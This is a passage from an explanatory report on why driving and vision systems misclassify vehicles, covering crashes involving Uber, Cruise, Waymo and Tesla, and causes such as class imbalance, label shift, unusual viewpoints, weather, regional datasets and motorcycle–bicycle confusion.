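Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its new software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and used both the positions and the label to predict the object's path. It could also predict that a pedestrian intended to cross away from a crosswalk.

The company also changed the braking rules. It removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. At that rate, deceleration reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's system was driving, which required moving Uber's radars to another frequency and deciding which system had priority over the brakes.

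Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of the software from September 2018. Uber told the NTSB that the new version labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact, when she was about 88 metres away. The new version also predicted that she would cross the road, and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that keeping the tracking history made the difference, because the new version contained all the changes plus others. It also labelled her as a pedestrian, so the simulation didn't test how it would have handled labels that kept changing. In addition, Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied.

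It is also uncertain whether the new braking rules cause more false alarms at higher speeds. Uber reported no increase after it removed the delay, but only at speeds up to 25 mph. The crash happened on a road where Uber had been testing at up to 45 mph.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, rather than the wrong labels, as the probable cause of the crash. It said she failed to watch them because she was looking at her phone. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before.

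The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that the streetlights would have made her visible, although the road looks very dark in the dashcam footage.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had also contributed to the crash by assessing the risks of its tests inadequately, supervising its operators poorly, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. In autumn 2017, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber checked the recordings infrequently, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash.

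Uber could have foreseen that people would cross the road there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its training prepared operators for jaywalkers. The NTSB accepted that an experimental classifier would make mistakes, but criticised Uber for not having enough protection for when it did. The contributing factors it listed included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

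### Correct labels and wrong predictions

A system can also recognise a vehicle but predict its movement wrongly. In March 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two sections joined by a flexible hinge. In its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise said its software had inaccurately predicted the bus's movement.

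According to Cruise, its car first saw both the front and rear sections of the bus, but then the rear section blocked its view of the front. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the front section, even though the rear section was slowing down right in front of the car, so the car braked too late. Cruise updated the software in 300 vehicles.

Waymo had a comparable failure in Phoenix that December. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, with the pickup angled across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the pickup and the tow truck were pointing in different directions. In February 2024, it filed a recall covering 444 vehicles.

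Neither company reported that its software had mislabeled a vehicle. If the software called the bus a bus and the pickup a truck, a confusion matrix would count both as correct. The pickup was a familiar type of vehicle in an unfamiliar arrangement. Vehicles on the road nearly always move in roughly the direction they face, so a predictor trained on ordinary traffic would learn to rely on that.

Two cars from the same fleet hit the same truck, which also matters for judging the risk. Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes from one another, cars that run the same software will tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same object.

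### Trailers across the road

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under a semi-trailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. Tesla said at the time that neither he nor Autopilot had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky. The NTSB (2022) lists Williston and Tempe among five crashes it investigated that involved assisted or automated driving.

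In its report on Williston, the NTSB concluded that Tesla's system did not identify the truck crossing the car's path and was not designed to. The system therefore missed the truck rather than mistaking it for another class of object. Better visibility wouldn't necessarily have helped a system that wasn't built to handle crossing traffic, though a white trailer may well be hard for a camera to pick out against the bright sky Tesla mentioned.

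A similar crash happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Tesla Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) cites the crash as an example from the agency's investigation of Autopilot. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it. The agency didn't publish what the software detected, so the resemblance to Williston doesn't prove that the software failed in the same way.

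### Teslas and motorcycles

In July 2022, Teslas hit and killed two motorcyclists on US freeways, one in California and one in Utah. CBS News' *U.S. agency probes Tesla crashes that killed 2 motorcyclists* reported that both crashes happened in darkness and that NHTSA suspected Tesla's driver assistance was on in both. In the Utah crash, a Model 3 ran into the back of a Harley-Davidson just after 1 a.m. The state's Department of Public Safety said in a statement carried by Insurance Journal (2022) that the driver had not seen the motorcyclist and had told officers that Autopilot was on.

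Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the same outlet that Autopilot was not recognising motorcyclists and that NHTSA should order a recall. The crashes are consistent with his claim, but also with other explanations. The software could have missed the motorcycles, mislabelled them, misjudged their distance, or detected them correctly but failed to brake.

The most detailed explanation comes from a video by the motorcycle channel FortNine, which RideApart's *Here's Why Tesla's Autopilot Might Have A Problem Seeing Motorcycles* summarised. Both motorcycles were cruisers with tail lights set low and close together. In the dark, a camera might pick up little of a motorcycle except its lights, which the software might mistake for those of a car much further away.

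Software could plausibly mistake a nearby motorcycle for a distant car, because a camera measures the angle between two lights and not the distance between them. Suppose a motorcycle has two lights 0.3 metres apart and is 20 metres ahead. A car with lights 1.5 metres apart would produce the same angle at 100 metres. If the software classified the motorcycle as that car, it would overestimate the distance by 80 metres.

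The low position of the lights would partly correct this error if the software also judged distance from their height in the image. Lights mounted at a given height appear lower in the image when they are nearer, so software that assumed the usual height for a car would judge low-set lights to be closer than they were. The theory is therefore most plausible if the software judged distance mainly by the spacing between the lights.

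The theory also depends on the cars having judged distance by camera alone. Radar measures distance directly, and Tesla had been removing it from its cars model by model. RideApart called the idea "just a theory", and nobody has backed it with data from the cars in the two crashes.

NHTSA said in 2022 that it might add the two crashes to its wider investigation of Autopilot. Its closing analysis, published in April 2024, covered 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. The analysis has no separate figures for motorcycles.

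NHTSA concentrated on the drivers. It could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it was five seconds or more. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road. This explains why drivers didn't intervene, but it leaves open why intervention was necessary.

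A third motorcyclist, Jeffrey Nissen, died near Seattle in April 2024, and the evidence from that crash is better. Krisher (2024), in *Tesla that killed a motorcyclist near Seattle*, reported that investigators had used the car's data to confirm that Full Self-Driving was on. This more capable Tesla driver-assistance system also handles turns and junctions but still requires supervision.

The Washington State Patrol's *Case Summary* describes a sunny afternoon and stop-and-go traffic. Nissen had stopped, and the Tesla was directly behind him. Its driver told troopers he had been looking at his phone. The data showed that the car had warned him twice because it couldn't detect his hands on the wheel, and that he had pressed the accelerator to override the speed set by the cruise control. The car then detected a potential collision and applied its emergency brakes, but he pressed the accelerator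 again, which overrode them.

Nissen's family sued Tesla in January 2026. In a press release titled *Family Sues Tesla After Autopilot Fails to Detect Motorcycle, Killing 28-Year-Old Rider*, the family's lawyers, Osborn Machler, claim that the system failed to recognise a stopped motorcycle. According to the State Patrol, however, the car detected something in front of it and tried to stop, which makes the claim hard to accept as it stands.

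The family could still be right that the system reacted too late. The summary doesn't specify how long before impact the brakes came on, whether the car would have stopped in time without the driver's intervention, or what label the software gave the motorcycle. According to The Daily Herald's *Stanwood family sues Tesla over deadly Autopilot crash*, the family also accuses Tesla of failing to warn drivers about the system's dangers, a claim that doesn't depend on the label. That January, prosecutors were still deciding whether to charge the driver.

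The tail-light theory can't easily explain this crash, which happened in daylight at low speed. The published evidence that the three deaths share a cause is weak, though they are often treated as one pattern.

### The horse-drawn carriage

A Swiss driver filmed his Tesla's display of the surrounding traffic as the car came up behind a horse-drawn carriage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 398* describes the carriage appearing as a truck, a car, and a person following a car. The database dates the incident to August 2022 and mentions no collision.

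If the software had no label for carriages, the carriage belonged to a novel class. The changing display fits that explanation. A carriage has wheels and a large body like a truck, but it also has people and animals in the open, so small changes in the view could change which class scored highest. One commentator, in a post the database collected, cited the case as an example of how networks struggle with out-of-distribution data and wondered how many carriages were in the training set.

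The evidence is a video of the car's screen rather than a log, so it shows what the car displayed, which may have differed from what the planner used. A car that displays a carriage as a truck may still slow down properly behind it, since both are large objects to avoid hitting. The more worrying errors would be mistaking the carriage for something faster or losing track of it as the label changed, as Uber's software did with Herzberg.

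### Military targeting and police stops

A wrong reading can also mislead a person who acts on it. In December 2021 the news site Defense One quoted Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force on an experimental target-recognition program. Its developers had trained it on images of a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force tested it on images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time, although its own estimate of its accuracy was about 90%.

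The change of viewing angle makes this a case of covariate shift. The gap between 90% and 25% also shows poor calibration, meaning the system's stated confidence did not match how often it was right. An analyst who trusted the 90% figure would expect one wrong answer in ten but get more than seven. Simpson was describing an experiment, not a strike, and his figures came without the test data, so they are better read as a warning than as a measurement.

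In August 2020, police looking for a stolen vehicle in Aurora, Colorado, stopped an SUV with a woman and four girls inside. Officers drew their guns, made the family lie face down in a car park and handcuffed some of them. The stop involved no classification error. The SUV's plate number matched that of the stolen vehicle, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle with plates from another state, Montana.

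The match relied on the plate number alone, and nobody compared the type of vehicle before the officers acted. Even a poor classifier, or an officer looking at the car, could have caught the mismatch, because an SUV is easy to tell from a motorcycle at close range in daylight.

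## How do gaps in the training data cause misclassification?

A network learns what a motorcycle looks like from labelled pictures of motorcycles, so errors become more likely if the training set has few of them, or none from the relevant angle, place or weather. For example, the missile classifier that failed on overhead images had been trained only on oblique ones.

### Why rare classes count for little in training

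A loss function gives each prediction a penalty, and training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty over the training images. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class. For an image of a motorcycle, the penalty is 0.105 if the softmax value for "motorcycle" is 0.9, and 2.303 if it is 0.1.

Suppose 4 of every 1,000 training images show motorcycles, roughly their share in the MIO-TCD contest. Raising the value for "motorcycle" from 0.1 to 0.9 on all four lowers the average loss by about 0.009. Raising the value for the correct class from 0.9 to 0.908 on the other 996 images lowers it by the same amount. Learning to recognise motorcycles therefore reduces the average loss no more than a tiny improvement on all the other images.

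Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard loss functions weight every example equally, although some mistakes are much more dangerous than others. They also warn that a detector may be less accurate on classes that rarely appear in its training data. Developers can give rare classes more weight in the loss, but this doesn't add new pictures. A large network may correctly label the few motorcycles it was trained on and still fail on new ones, because it has learned details of those particular machines.

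### How class frequencies change the answer

Bayes' rule shows how much label shift can change the correct answer. The odds that an image x shows a motorcycle rather than a bicycle are:

P(motorcycle | x) / P(bicycle | x) = [P(x | motorcycle) / P(x | bicycle)] × [P(motorcycle) / P(bicycle)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well the image fits each class, and the second compares how common the classes are. If a motorcycle is three times as likely as a bicycle to produce a particular blurred image, but the training data has ten bicycles per motorcycle, the odds of "motorcycle" are 3 × 1/10, or 0.3, and its probability is 0.3/1.3, or 23%. A well-trained network will label the image "bicycle" because that is the more probable answer given that data.

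On a motorway with ten motorcycles per bicycle, the odds that the same image shows a motorcycle are 3 × 10, or 30 to 1. The correct probability is therefore 30/31, or 97%, but the network still outputs 23%.

Engineers can correct for this label shift without retraining. They multiply each softmax value by the class's frequency in the new place, divide by its frequency in the training data, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Here the motorcycle share rises from 1/11 to 10/11, so they multiply the motorcycle value by 10 and divide the bicycle value by 10. The motorcycle value becomes 2.31 and the bicycle value 0.077, which rescale to 97% and 3%.

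The correction works only if each class looks the same in both places. Suppose the motorway's motorcycles are mostly large touring machines, which seldom produce that blurred shape, so a bicycle is now three times as likely as a motorcycle to produce it. The true odds of a motorcycle are then 10 × 1/3, a probability of 77%, but the correction still gives 97%. Engineers also need a good estimate of the new class frequencies, and the softmax values must be well calibrated on the training distribution.

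### Unfamiliar angles

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how networks handle familiar objects at unusual angles. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, 20 of them vehicles, including a school bus and a motor scooter. They rendered each one against a plain background and gave the images to Inception-v3, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

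On 36 ordinary upright views of each object, the network was right 83% of the time, slightly better than on real photographs. When Alcorn and colleagues chose rotations, positions and distances at random, the network labelled only 3.09% of the images correctly for the median object.

The researchers also started from poses the network had labelled correctly and changed one angle at a time. Typically, the smallest change that produced an error was about 8 degrees of pitch (tilting forwards or backwards), 9 degrees of roll or 10 degrees of yaw.

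The 3% figure comes from random rotations and distances, which make an upside-down bus as likely as an upright one and some objects very small, so it doesn't estimate how often a car's vision system would misidentify the vehicles around it. But the errors weren't limited to one network. The researchers gave YOLOv3, a detector trained on COCO, poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence. YOLOv3 correctly labelled 28% of the motor scooter poses and 0.3% of the school bus poses. On a small sample of poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly, YOLOv3 was right 60% of the time for both vehicles.

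Alcorn and colleagues offered two explanations. Photographers favour certain views, so the training images may leave out most others. The networks may also fail on views only slightly different from those they have seen, in which case the training data is only part of the problem.

Networks have improved since then. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports that a strong later network, EfficientNet, mislabelled 14.5% of randomly rotated objects. Alcorn and colleagues also varied distance and position, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable, but much of the improvement is probably real.

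Ollikka and colleagues then showed 51 everyday objects, upright and rotated, to people and to other networks, and had both choose between two labels each time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Upright, % correct | Rotated, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People with unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
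| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |

Nearly half of the rotated images were ones that EfficientNet had mislabelled, which made the test harder for similar networks. On the rest, the five networks averaged 80%, still well below people. The three named models, which give text answers to questions about images, date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Gemini's result shows that accuracy doesn't have to drop on rotated objects.

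Later research suggests that the problem has shrunk more in some models than in others. In tests on household objects, *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that some recent vision models handled unseen viewpoints fairly well, while others performed much worse at extreme ones. *Every9D-22M* (2026) compared datasets for estimating which way an object faces. Models did worse on datasets they weren't trained on, and the drop was largest for those trained on ImageNet3D, whose pictures are mostly taken from about the same level as the object. Traffic cameras on poles view vehicles from well above that level.

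### Weather and damaged images

A corruption benchmark adds fog, blur or noise to clean test images at increasing strengths without changing the labels, so any loss of accuracy comes from the corruption. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in a driving simulator. Five detectors trained on COCO looked for a stop sign as a car approached it, and the researchers checked whether the detectors' average confidence passed a threshold while the car still had room to stop.

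Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect, and performance dropped when something blocked the view in bad weather. Weather also affects how early the car needs to recognise the sign. By the formula that Vassilev and colleagues used, a car travelling at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt.

The test used a stop sign rather than vehicles, and the team checked its simulated results against real recordings only qualitatively. The test also doesn't separate two effects of fog. Fog makes an image unlike the training images, which developers can address by adding foggy images to the training data. It also hides detail, and if the pixels no longer show whether a two-wheeler has pedals, more training data can't recover that information.

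Lighting also had some effect in the rotation experiment. For the median object, accuracy differed by up to 2.3 percentage points between bright, medium and dark scenes. Alcorn and colleagues treated this difference as minor, but it is large relative to an accuracy of 3%.

Changes to the camera system can also alter images, even in the same weather. Abrecht and colleagues list new camera types, different image processing and ageing sensors as sources of shift. If a manufacturer replaces a camera, training data that was adequate for the old one could therefore have a gap.

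### New places

*IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Indian Driving Dataset, which has 10,004 images from drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. Its labels include the auto-rickshaw, a three-wheeled taxi that has no label in Cityscapes and is therefore a novel class for a network trained on Cityscapes. Familiar classes also look different, because cars show more wear and motorcycles often carry several people.

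The dataset also has fallback labels, including one for vehicles that fit none of the named classes. Its labels form a four-level hierarchy, from 30 narrow classes to 7 broad ones. The broader levels merge classes that annotators find hard to tell apart, so a network can be right at a broad level even if it gets the narrow class wrong.

A fallback label gives the network a correct answer for an unusual vehicle, but that label can be hard to learn. The network that Varma and colleagues trained on the Indian images scored below 25% on the "vehicle fallback" class. One likely reason is that a class of leftover vehicles has no typical appearance.

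Networks were also tested across datasets. These networks label every pixel, so IoU compares the pixels they label "bicycle" with the true bicycle pixels. The table gives IoU in per cent, and the last column is the average over the 16 labels used in the comparison, which exclude auto-rickshaws.

| Trained on | Tested on | Motorcycle | Bicycle | Car | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 60 | 76 | 94 | 76 |
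| Cityscapes | India | 47 | 10 | 58 | 34 |
| India | India | 80 | 42 | 89 | 70 |
| India | Cityscapes | 34 | 55 | 85 | 49 |

The average score of the network trained on Cityscapes fell from 76 to 34 when it was tested on Indian data. Its label list included every label in the comparison, so missing labels can't explain the drop. Motorcycles make up a far larger share of the Indian data than of Cityscapes, and a network trained on the Indian data did much better on motorcycles than on bicycles. Varma and colleagues attributed the second network's poor bicycle results to the small number of bicycle pixels, and found significant confusion between bicycles and motorcycles.

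Label shift probably accounts for part of the Cityscapes network's score of 10 on Indian bicycles. Suppose a scene has 100 bicycle pixels and 2,000 motorcycle pixels, and a network correctly labels 76 of the bicycle pixels but also labels a tenth of the motorcycle pixels "bicycle". Its bicycle IoU is 76 divided by 300, or 25%. With only 100 motorcycle pixels and the same error rates, it would be 69%. Label shift would also help explain why the network trained in India scored higher on bicycles in Cityscapes than on those in Indian images.

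Newer detectors show the same kind of gap. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) reports results for only cars, buses and trucks in Indian traffic-camera images. The best detector trained on local images reached a mean average precision of 0.67, compared with 0.40 with COCO training. This difference reflects both geography and camera position, since COCO consists of everyday photographs. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), which tests models on road scenes from Bangladesh, still describes geographic coverage as a central limitation of driving data.

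### Rare objects

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a test set of corner cases, which are unusual objects that block a car's path or are about to. The set has 1,500 scenes containing 5,937 such objects in 34 classes. More than 90% of the objects belong to uncommon classes, and the rest are unusual examples of common ones, such as an odd-looking cyclist.

Most of the scenes came from ONCE, a Chinese driving dataset with a million scenes. The team used lidar to find objects near the car, then discarded buildings, other background, and anything an existing detector recognised. This left about a tenth of the scenes. People checked those and kept 1,057, or roughly one in every 950 of the original scenes.

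Li and colleagues then tested detectors trained on three large driving datasets. They measured average recall, the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well the predicted box must fit. The best detector scored 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on the dataset it was trained for. When the predicted and true boxes only needed an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5, it found 23.2% of the objects.

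These scores count a corner case as found even if the detector gives it the wrong label, so they mostly measure missed objects. Most of the corner cases are traffic cones, barriers and similar objects. The set is also deliberately hard, because the team removed objects that a detector could already recognise. Still, the best detector's recall was only 27.5% on unusual examples of common classes such as cars and cyclists, which suggests that a detector can be trained on a class and still miss unusual examples of it.

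### When the labels disagree

Some errors come from the labels rather than from missing images. An electric bicycle may look almost identical to an ordinary one, especially at a distance, but *Mixed Signals* labels it as a motorcycle and other datasets may not. Mopeds and cargo bikes raise the same problem, since some mopeds have pedals as well as motors and some cargo bikes have electric assistance.

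Suppose a developer combines datasets, and annotators have labelled 70% of the e-bikes "bicycle" and 30% "motorcycle". If the images don't show which labelling rule the annotators followed, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives every e-bike a probability of 0.7 for "bicycle" and 0.3 for "motorcycle". More images with the same mix of labels will make its 0.7 estimate more precise but won't resolve the disagreement.

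Datasets also differ in how finely they divide vehicles. In the Waymo data that Li and colleagues used, every recognisable vehicle has the same label, "vehicle", so a detector trained on it can't tell a car from a truck. To compare detectors trained on different datasets, Li and colleagues had to merge the vehicle classes into one.

A bicycle on a car rack is also hard to label, because it is clearly a bicycle but moves as part of the car. An annotator could mark it as a bicycle, include it in the car's box or leave it unmarked. If annotators mark it as a bicycle, the detector may correctly report a bicycle travelling at motorway speed, which could mislead a predictor that has separate rules for bicycles. If they leave it unmarked, training treats a clearly visible bicycle as something else.

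Some dataset builders reduce labelling mistakes by having several people label each image. *BMD-45* used between three and nine volunteers per image and combined their answers, largely by majority vote. This removes many careless errors, but it works less well when the labelling rule is unclear. If each of five people has a 60% chance of calling a moped a motorcycle, the majority will choose "motorcycle" for about 68% of mopeds and "bicycle" for the rest. The finished dataset has only one label per moped, so the disagreement is no longer visible.

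The volunteers for that dataset also started from labels suggested by a detector, which they could correct. This saves a lot of work, but people may accept a plausible suggestion for an ambiguous vehicle, so some of the detector's confusions could end up in the training data. Abrecht and colleagues warn that poor labels make a model's test results unreliable and can introduce systematic errors into the model.

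### Does more data solve the problem?

More data helps when it fills the relevant gap, as local images did for detectors on Indian roads. The number of images or bounding boxes is a poor guide to whether a dataset will do this. *BMD-45* compared detectors trained on its own images from Bengaluru with detectors trained on UA-DETRAC, a Chinese traffic dataset. UA-DETRAC has 1.21 million boxes from 24 locations, while the Bengaluru training set has 375,000 boxes from a network of 3,679 cameras. In Bengaluru, the best detector trained on UA-DETRAC reached a mean average precision of 33.6%, compared with 83.8% with local training. UA-DETRAC has only four vehicle classes, which explains some of the difference, but the paper reports that a difference remains after allowing for this.

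Variety in the training data seems to matter even within one country. The same team tested detectors on traffic-camera images after training them on either TrafficCAM, a small set of images from Indian traffic cameras, or the Indian Driving Dataset, which was filmed from cars. The best detector trained on TrafficCAM scored 0.39, lower than the 0.46 for the best one trained on the Indian Driving Dataset, even though TrafficCAM's images came from the same type of camera as the test images. The team attributed this to TrafficCAM's small size and narrow range of views.

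A better score on ordinary data also doesn't guarantee a better score on unusual data. The table lists the six standard detectors that Li and colleagues trained on Waymo images, ordered by their average precision on Waymo's own test data.

| Detector | Average precision on Waymo, % | Average recall on corner cases, % |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse R-CNN | 38.8 | 10.1 |
| RetinaNet | 39.7 | 8.4 |
| Deformable DETR | 40.4 | 7.3 |
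| Faster R-CNN | 40.9 | 6.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.6 | 6.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN with Swin | 44.2 | 5.4 |

Among detectors trained on Waymo, the better a detector scored on that dataset, the fewer corner cases it found. This isn't a general rule, since detectors trained on the other two datasets show no clear relationship in either direction. It may also partly reflect the metrics, because recall favours detectors that draw many boxes, while average precision penalises wrong boxes. Still, in each of the three groups, the detector that found the most corner cases was not the one with the best ordinary score.

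Adding training data to fill a gap can help mainly with the objects in that data. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on unusual poses of their 30 objects, and its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate was still 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what those particular objects looked like from odd angles, rather than what a bus or van looks like in general. This isn't very surprising with so few objects in the training set, and using many more per class might have worked better.

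The evidence from very large training sets is mixed. Ollikka and colleagues tested five image-only networks, and the most robust, trained on 3.6 billion images, identified only 70.1% of rotated objects correctly. Gemini came close to human accuracy, possibly because its training data was different or because it could process the two labels together with the image. Outsiders can't easily tell which without knowing what Google trained it on.

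Rare cases also accumulate slowly. If a type of vehicle appears in one scene in 100,000, a dataset of a million scenes will have about ten examples of it. Collecting 1,000 examples at that rate would take 100 million scenes.

There are also many rare types. Li and colleagues compare the distribution of their corner cases to Zipf's law, under which the second most common type is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. If the most common type has 10,000 examples, 100 types will have at least 100 examples each, and another 900 will have between 10 and 99. Doubling the dataset increases the first group to 200 types and the second to 1,800, because many types that had fewer than ten examples now have at least ten. Collecting more data therefore covers more of the traffic on the road, but also turns up more types of vehicle with too few examples to learn from.

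## Why do motorcycles and bicycles look alike to a network?

Motorcycles and bicycles share most of their visible structure. Both have two wheels in line, a frame between them, handlebars, a saddle and a rider sitting in the open. The parts that differ are smaller, and a camera may not capture them at a distance or in dense traffic. A network can therefore confuse the two classes even if its training set had many examples of both. It may also learn to rely on the background instead of the vehicle.

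### The parts that differ

A motorcycle has an engine, a fuel tank, foot pegs and wide tyres, while a bicycle has pedals, thin tubes and narrow tyres. *DSV-LFS* (2025) uses a language model's descriptions to outline objects in images. Its description of a motorcycle covers most of these parts and adds larger lights, but the first "unique" feature it lists is two large wheels, one behind the other, with a frame between them, which a bicycle also has.

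Some older systems looked for particular parts. *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model* (2025) describes a bicycle detector, designed for side views, that searched for two ellipses (the wheels) and two triangles (the frame). From the front or back, the wheels look like narrow upright bars, the triangles aren't visible, and the front wheel and the rider's legs hide much of a motorcycle's engine.

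Messelodi and Modena (2004), in *Vision-based bicycle/motorcycle classification with Support Vector Machines*, built a classifier to separate the two classes. It examined the wheel regions in traffic video and treated different directions of travel separately, presumably because wheels look different from the side and the front. It was right 93% of the time. Messelodi, Modena and Cattoni (2007), in *Vision-based bicycle/motorcycle classification*, tested a later version at several urban junctions and reached 96.7%. The wheels alone are therefore enough to tell most motorcycles from bicycles, at least when the camera has a good view of them.

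The same problem arises among bicycles. In *BIKED* (2021), a network classifying pictures of bicycles by type had trouble with track bikes, which differ from other bicycles mainly in having a single gear. The sprockets on the rear wheel are easy to miss in a picture. A classifier that used design measurements instead of pictures had less trouble.

### How many pixels the parts cover

For a simple camera, an object's size in pixels is the focal length in pixels times the object's real size, divided by its distance. The table applies this formula to a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, using rough typical sizes for the parts.

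| | Real size | Pixels at 25 m | Pixels at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider and machine, height | 1.7 m | 82 | 20 |
| Rider and machine, width from the front | 0.8 m | 38 | 10 |
| Engine, length from the side | 0.5 m | 24 | 6 |
| Motorcycle tyre, width | 0.12 m | 6 | 1.4 |
| Pedal, width | 0.1 m | 5 | 1.2 |
| Bicycle tyre, width | 0.04 m | 2 | 0.5 |

At 25 metres, the difference between the tyres is about four pixels. At 100 metres it is less than one, and a pedal covers about one pixel, which blends into the road behind it. If the software halves the width and height of the image to save computing time, every figure in the table halves too.

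Researchers often leave such small objects out of their datasets. Goyal, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting, Tracking and Counting Motorcycle Rider Traffic Violations on Unconstrained Roads*, discarded boxes smaller than 900 square pixels because they added noise to the training data. For the camera described in the table, the box around a rider seen from the front drops below that size at about 47 metres. By the formula that Vassilev and colleagues used, a car travelling at 30 mph needs 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt. It may therefore have to react to a rider at a distance where the training data has no examples.

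Other vehicles also hide parts of motorcycles. *Motorcycle detection and classification in urban Scenarios* (Espinosa, Velastin and Branch, 2018) used drone footage of city traffic in which 60% of the annotated motorcycles were partly hidden. Its detector's average precision was 75% on these images and 92% on a set with almost nothing hidden, but the second set had only seven motorcycles, so the gap is weak evidence of how much hidden parts matter. The 75% may also be too high, because the drone images show only 220 motorcycles and the researchers split the images at random between training and testing, so the same motorcycle could appear in both.

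Night-time cameras sometimes use near-infrared lamps, but parts of bicycles and motorcycles can absorb most of that light, which makes the vehicles hard to recognise even at close range.

### What lidar and radar return

Lidar's laser pulses produce a cloud of points. If the pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they land about 9 by 17 centimetres apart at 25 metres, and 35 by 70 centimetres apart at 100 metres. A rider and machine seen from the front would return at most about 90 points at 25 metres, which can outline a person on something narrow. At 100 metres they would return at most five or six, too few to show whether the machine has an engine.

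Radar uses radio waves to measure distance, speed and direction, and it works well in rain, fog and darkness. *Towards Autonomous Riding* (Hassanin, Alsheikh and colleagues, 2025), a review of sensing for two-wheelers, notes that radar gives less detail than a camera. Speed can still separate some motorcycles from bicycles, because a two-wheeler approaching at 80 km/h is almost certainly a motorcycle, though one approaching at 20 km/h could be either. Radar measures only speed towards or away from the sensor, so it registers almost no speed for a motorcycle crossing straight in front of the car. A motorcycle contains more metal than a bicycle, so it should usually reflect radio waves more strongly, but the strength of the reflection changes with the angle.

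### The rider

The rider looks much the same on both machines and often takes up more of the image than the parts that distinguish them. Many networks average each feature over every position in the image or box before they compute the logits. For example, if a feature detects engines, its value on a motorcycle with a fully visible engine might be 5 at 10 of 100 positions and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 0.5. If the network multiplies this average by 4, the engine adds 2 to the motorcycle logit. If everything else fits both classes equally, a softmax over the two classes then gives "motorcycle" 0.88.

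If the rider's leg covers 8 of the 10 positions, the average drops to 0.1, the engine adds only 0.4, and the value for "motorcycle" falls to 0.60. The leg fits both classes equally well, so it doesn't make up for the hidden engine.

The contest network EDeN labelled bicycles "pedestrian" more often than "motorcycle", which fits this explanation. Goyal and colleagues also found that the overlap between rider and machine causes errors, although their two classes were riders and motorcycles. They concluded that the shared pixels lowered their detector's confidence in some boxes, which it could then delete as duplicates. Detectors usually delete a box that overlaps a more confident one, to avoid reporting the same object twice.

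Researchers trained a detector on motorcycles alone and added riders afterwards, which raised mean average precision from 73.6% to 82.6%. The same two-stage training lowered it from 90.0% to 83.5% when the two classes were riders' heads with and without helmets, whose boxes overlap much less. This contrast suggests that overlap between boxes makes two classes harder to learn together, although the researchers tested on only 310 images.

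### Shortcuts

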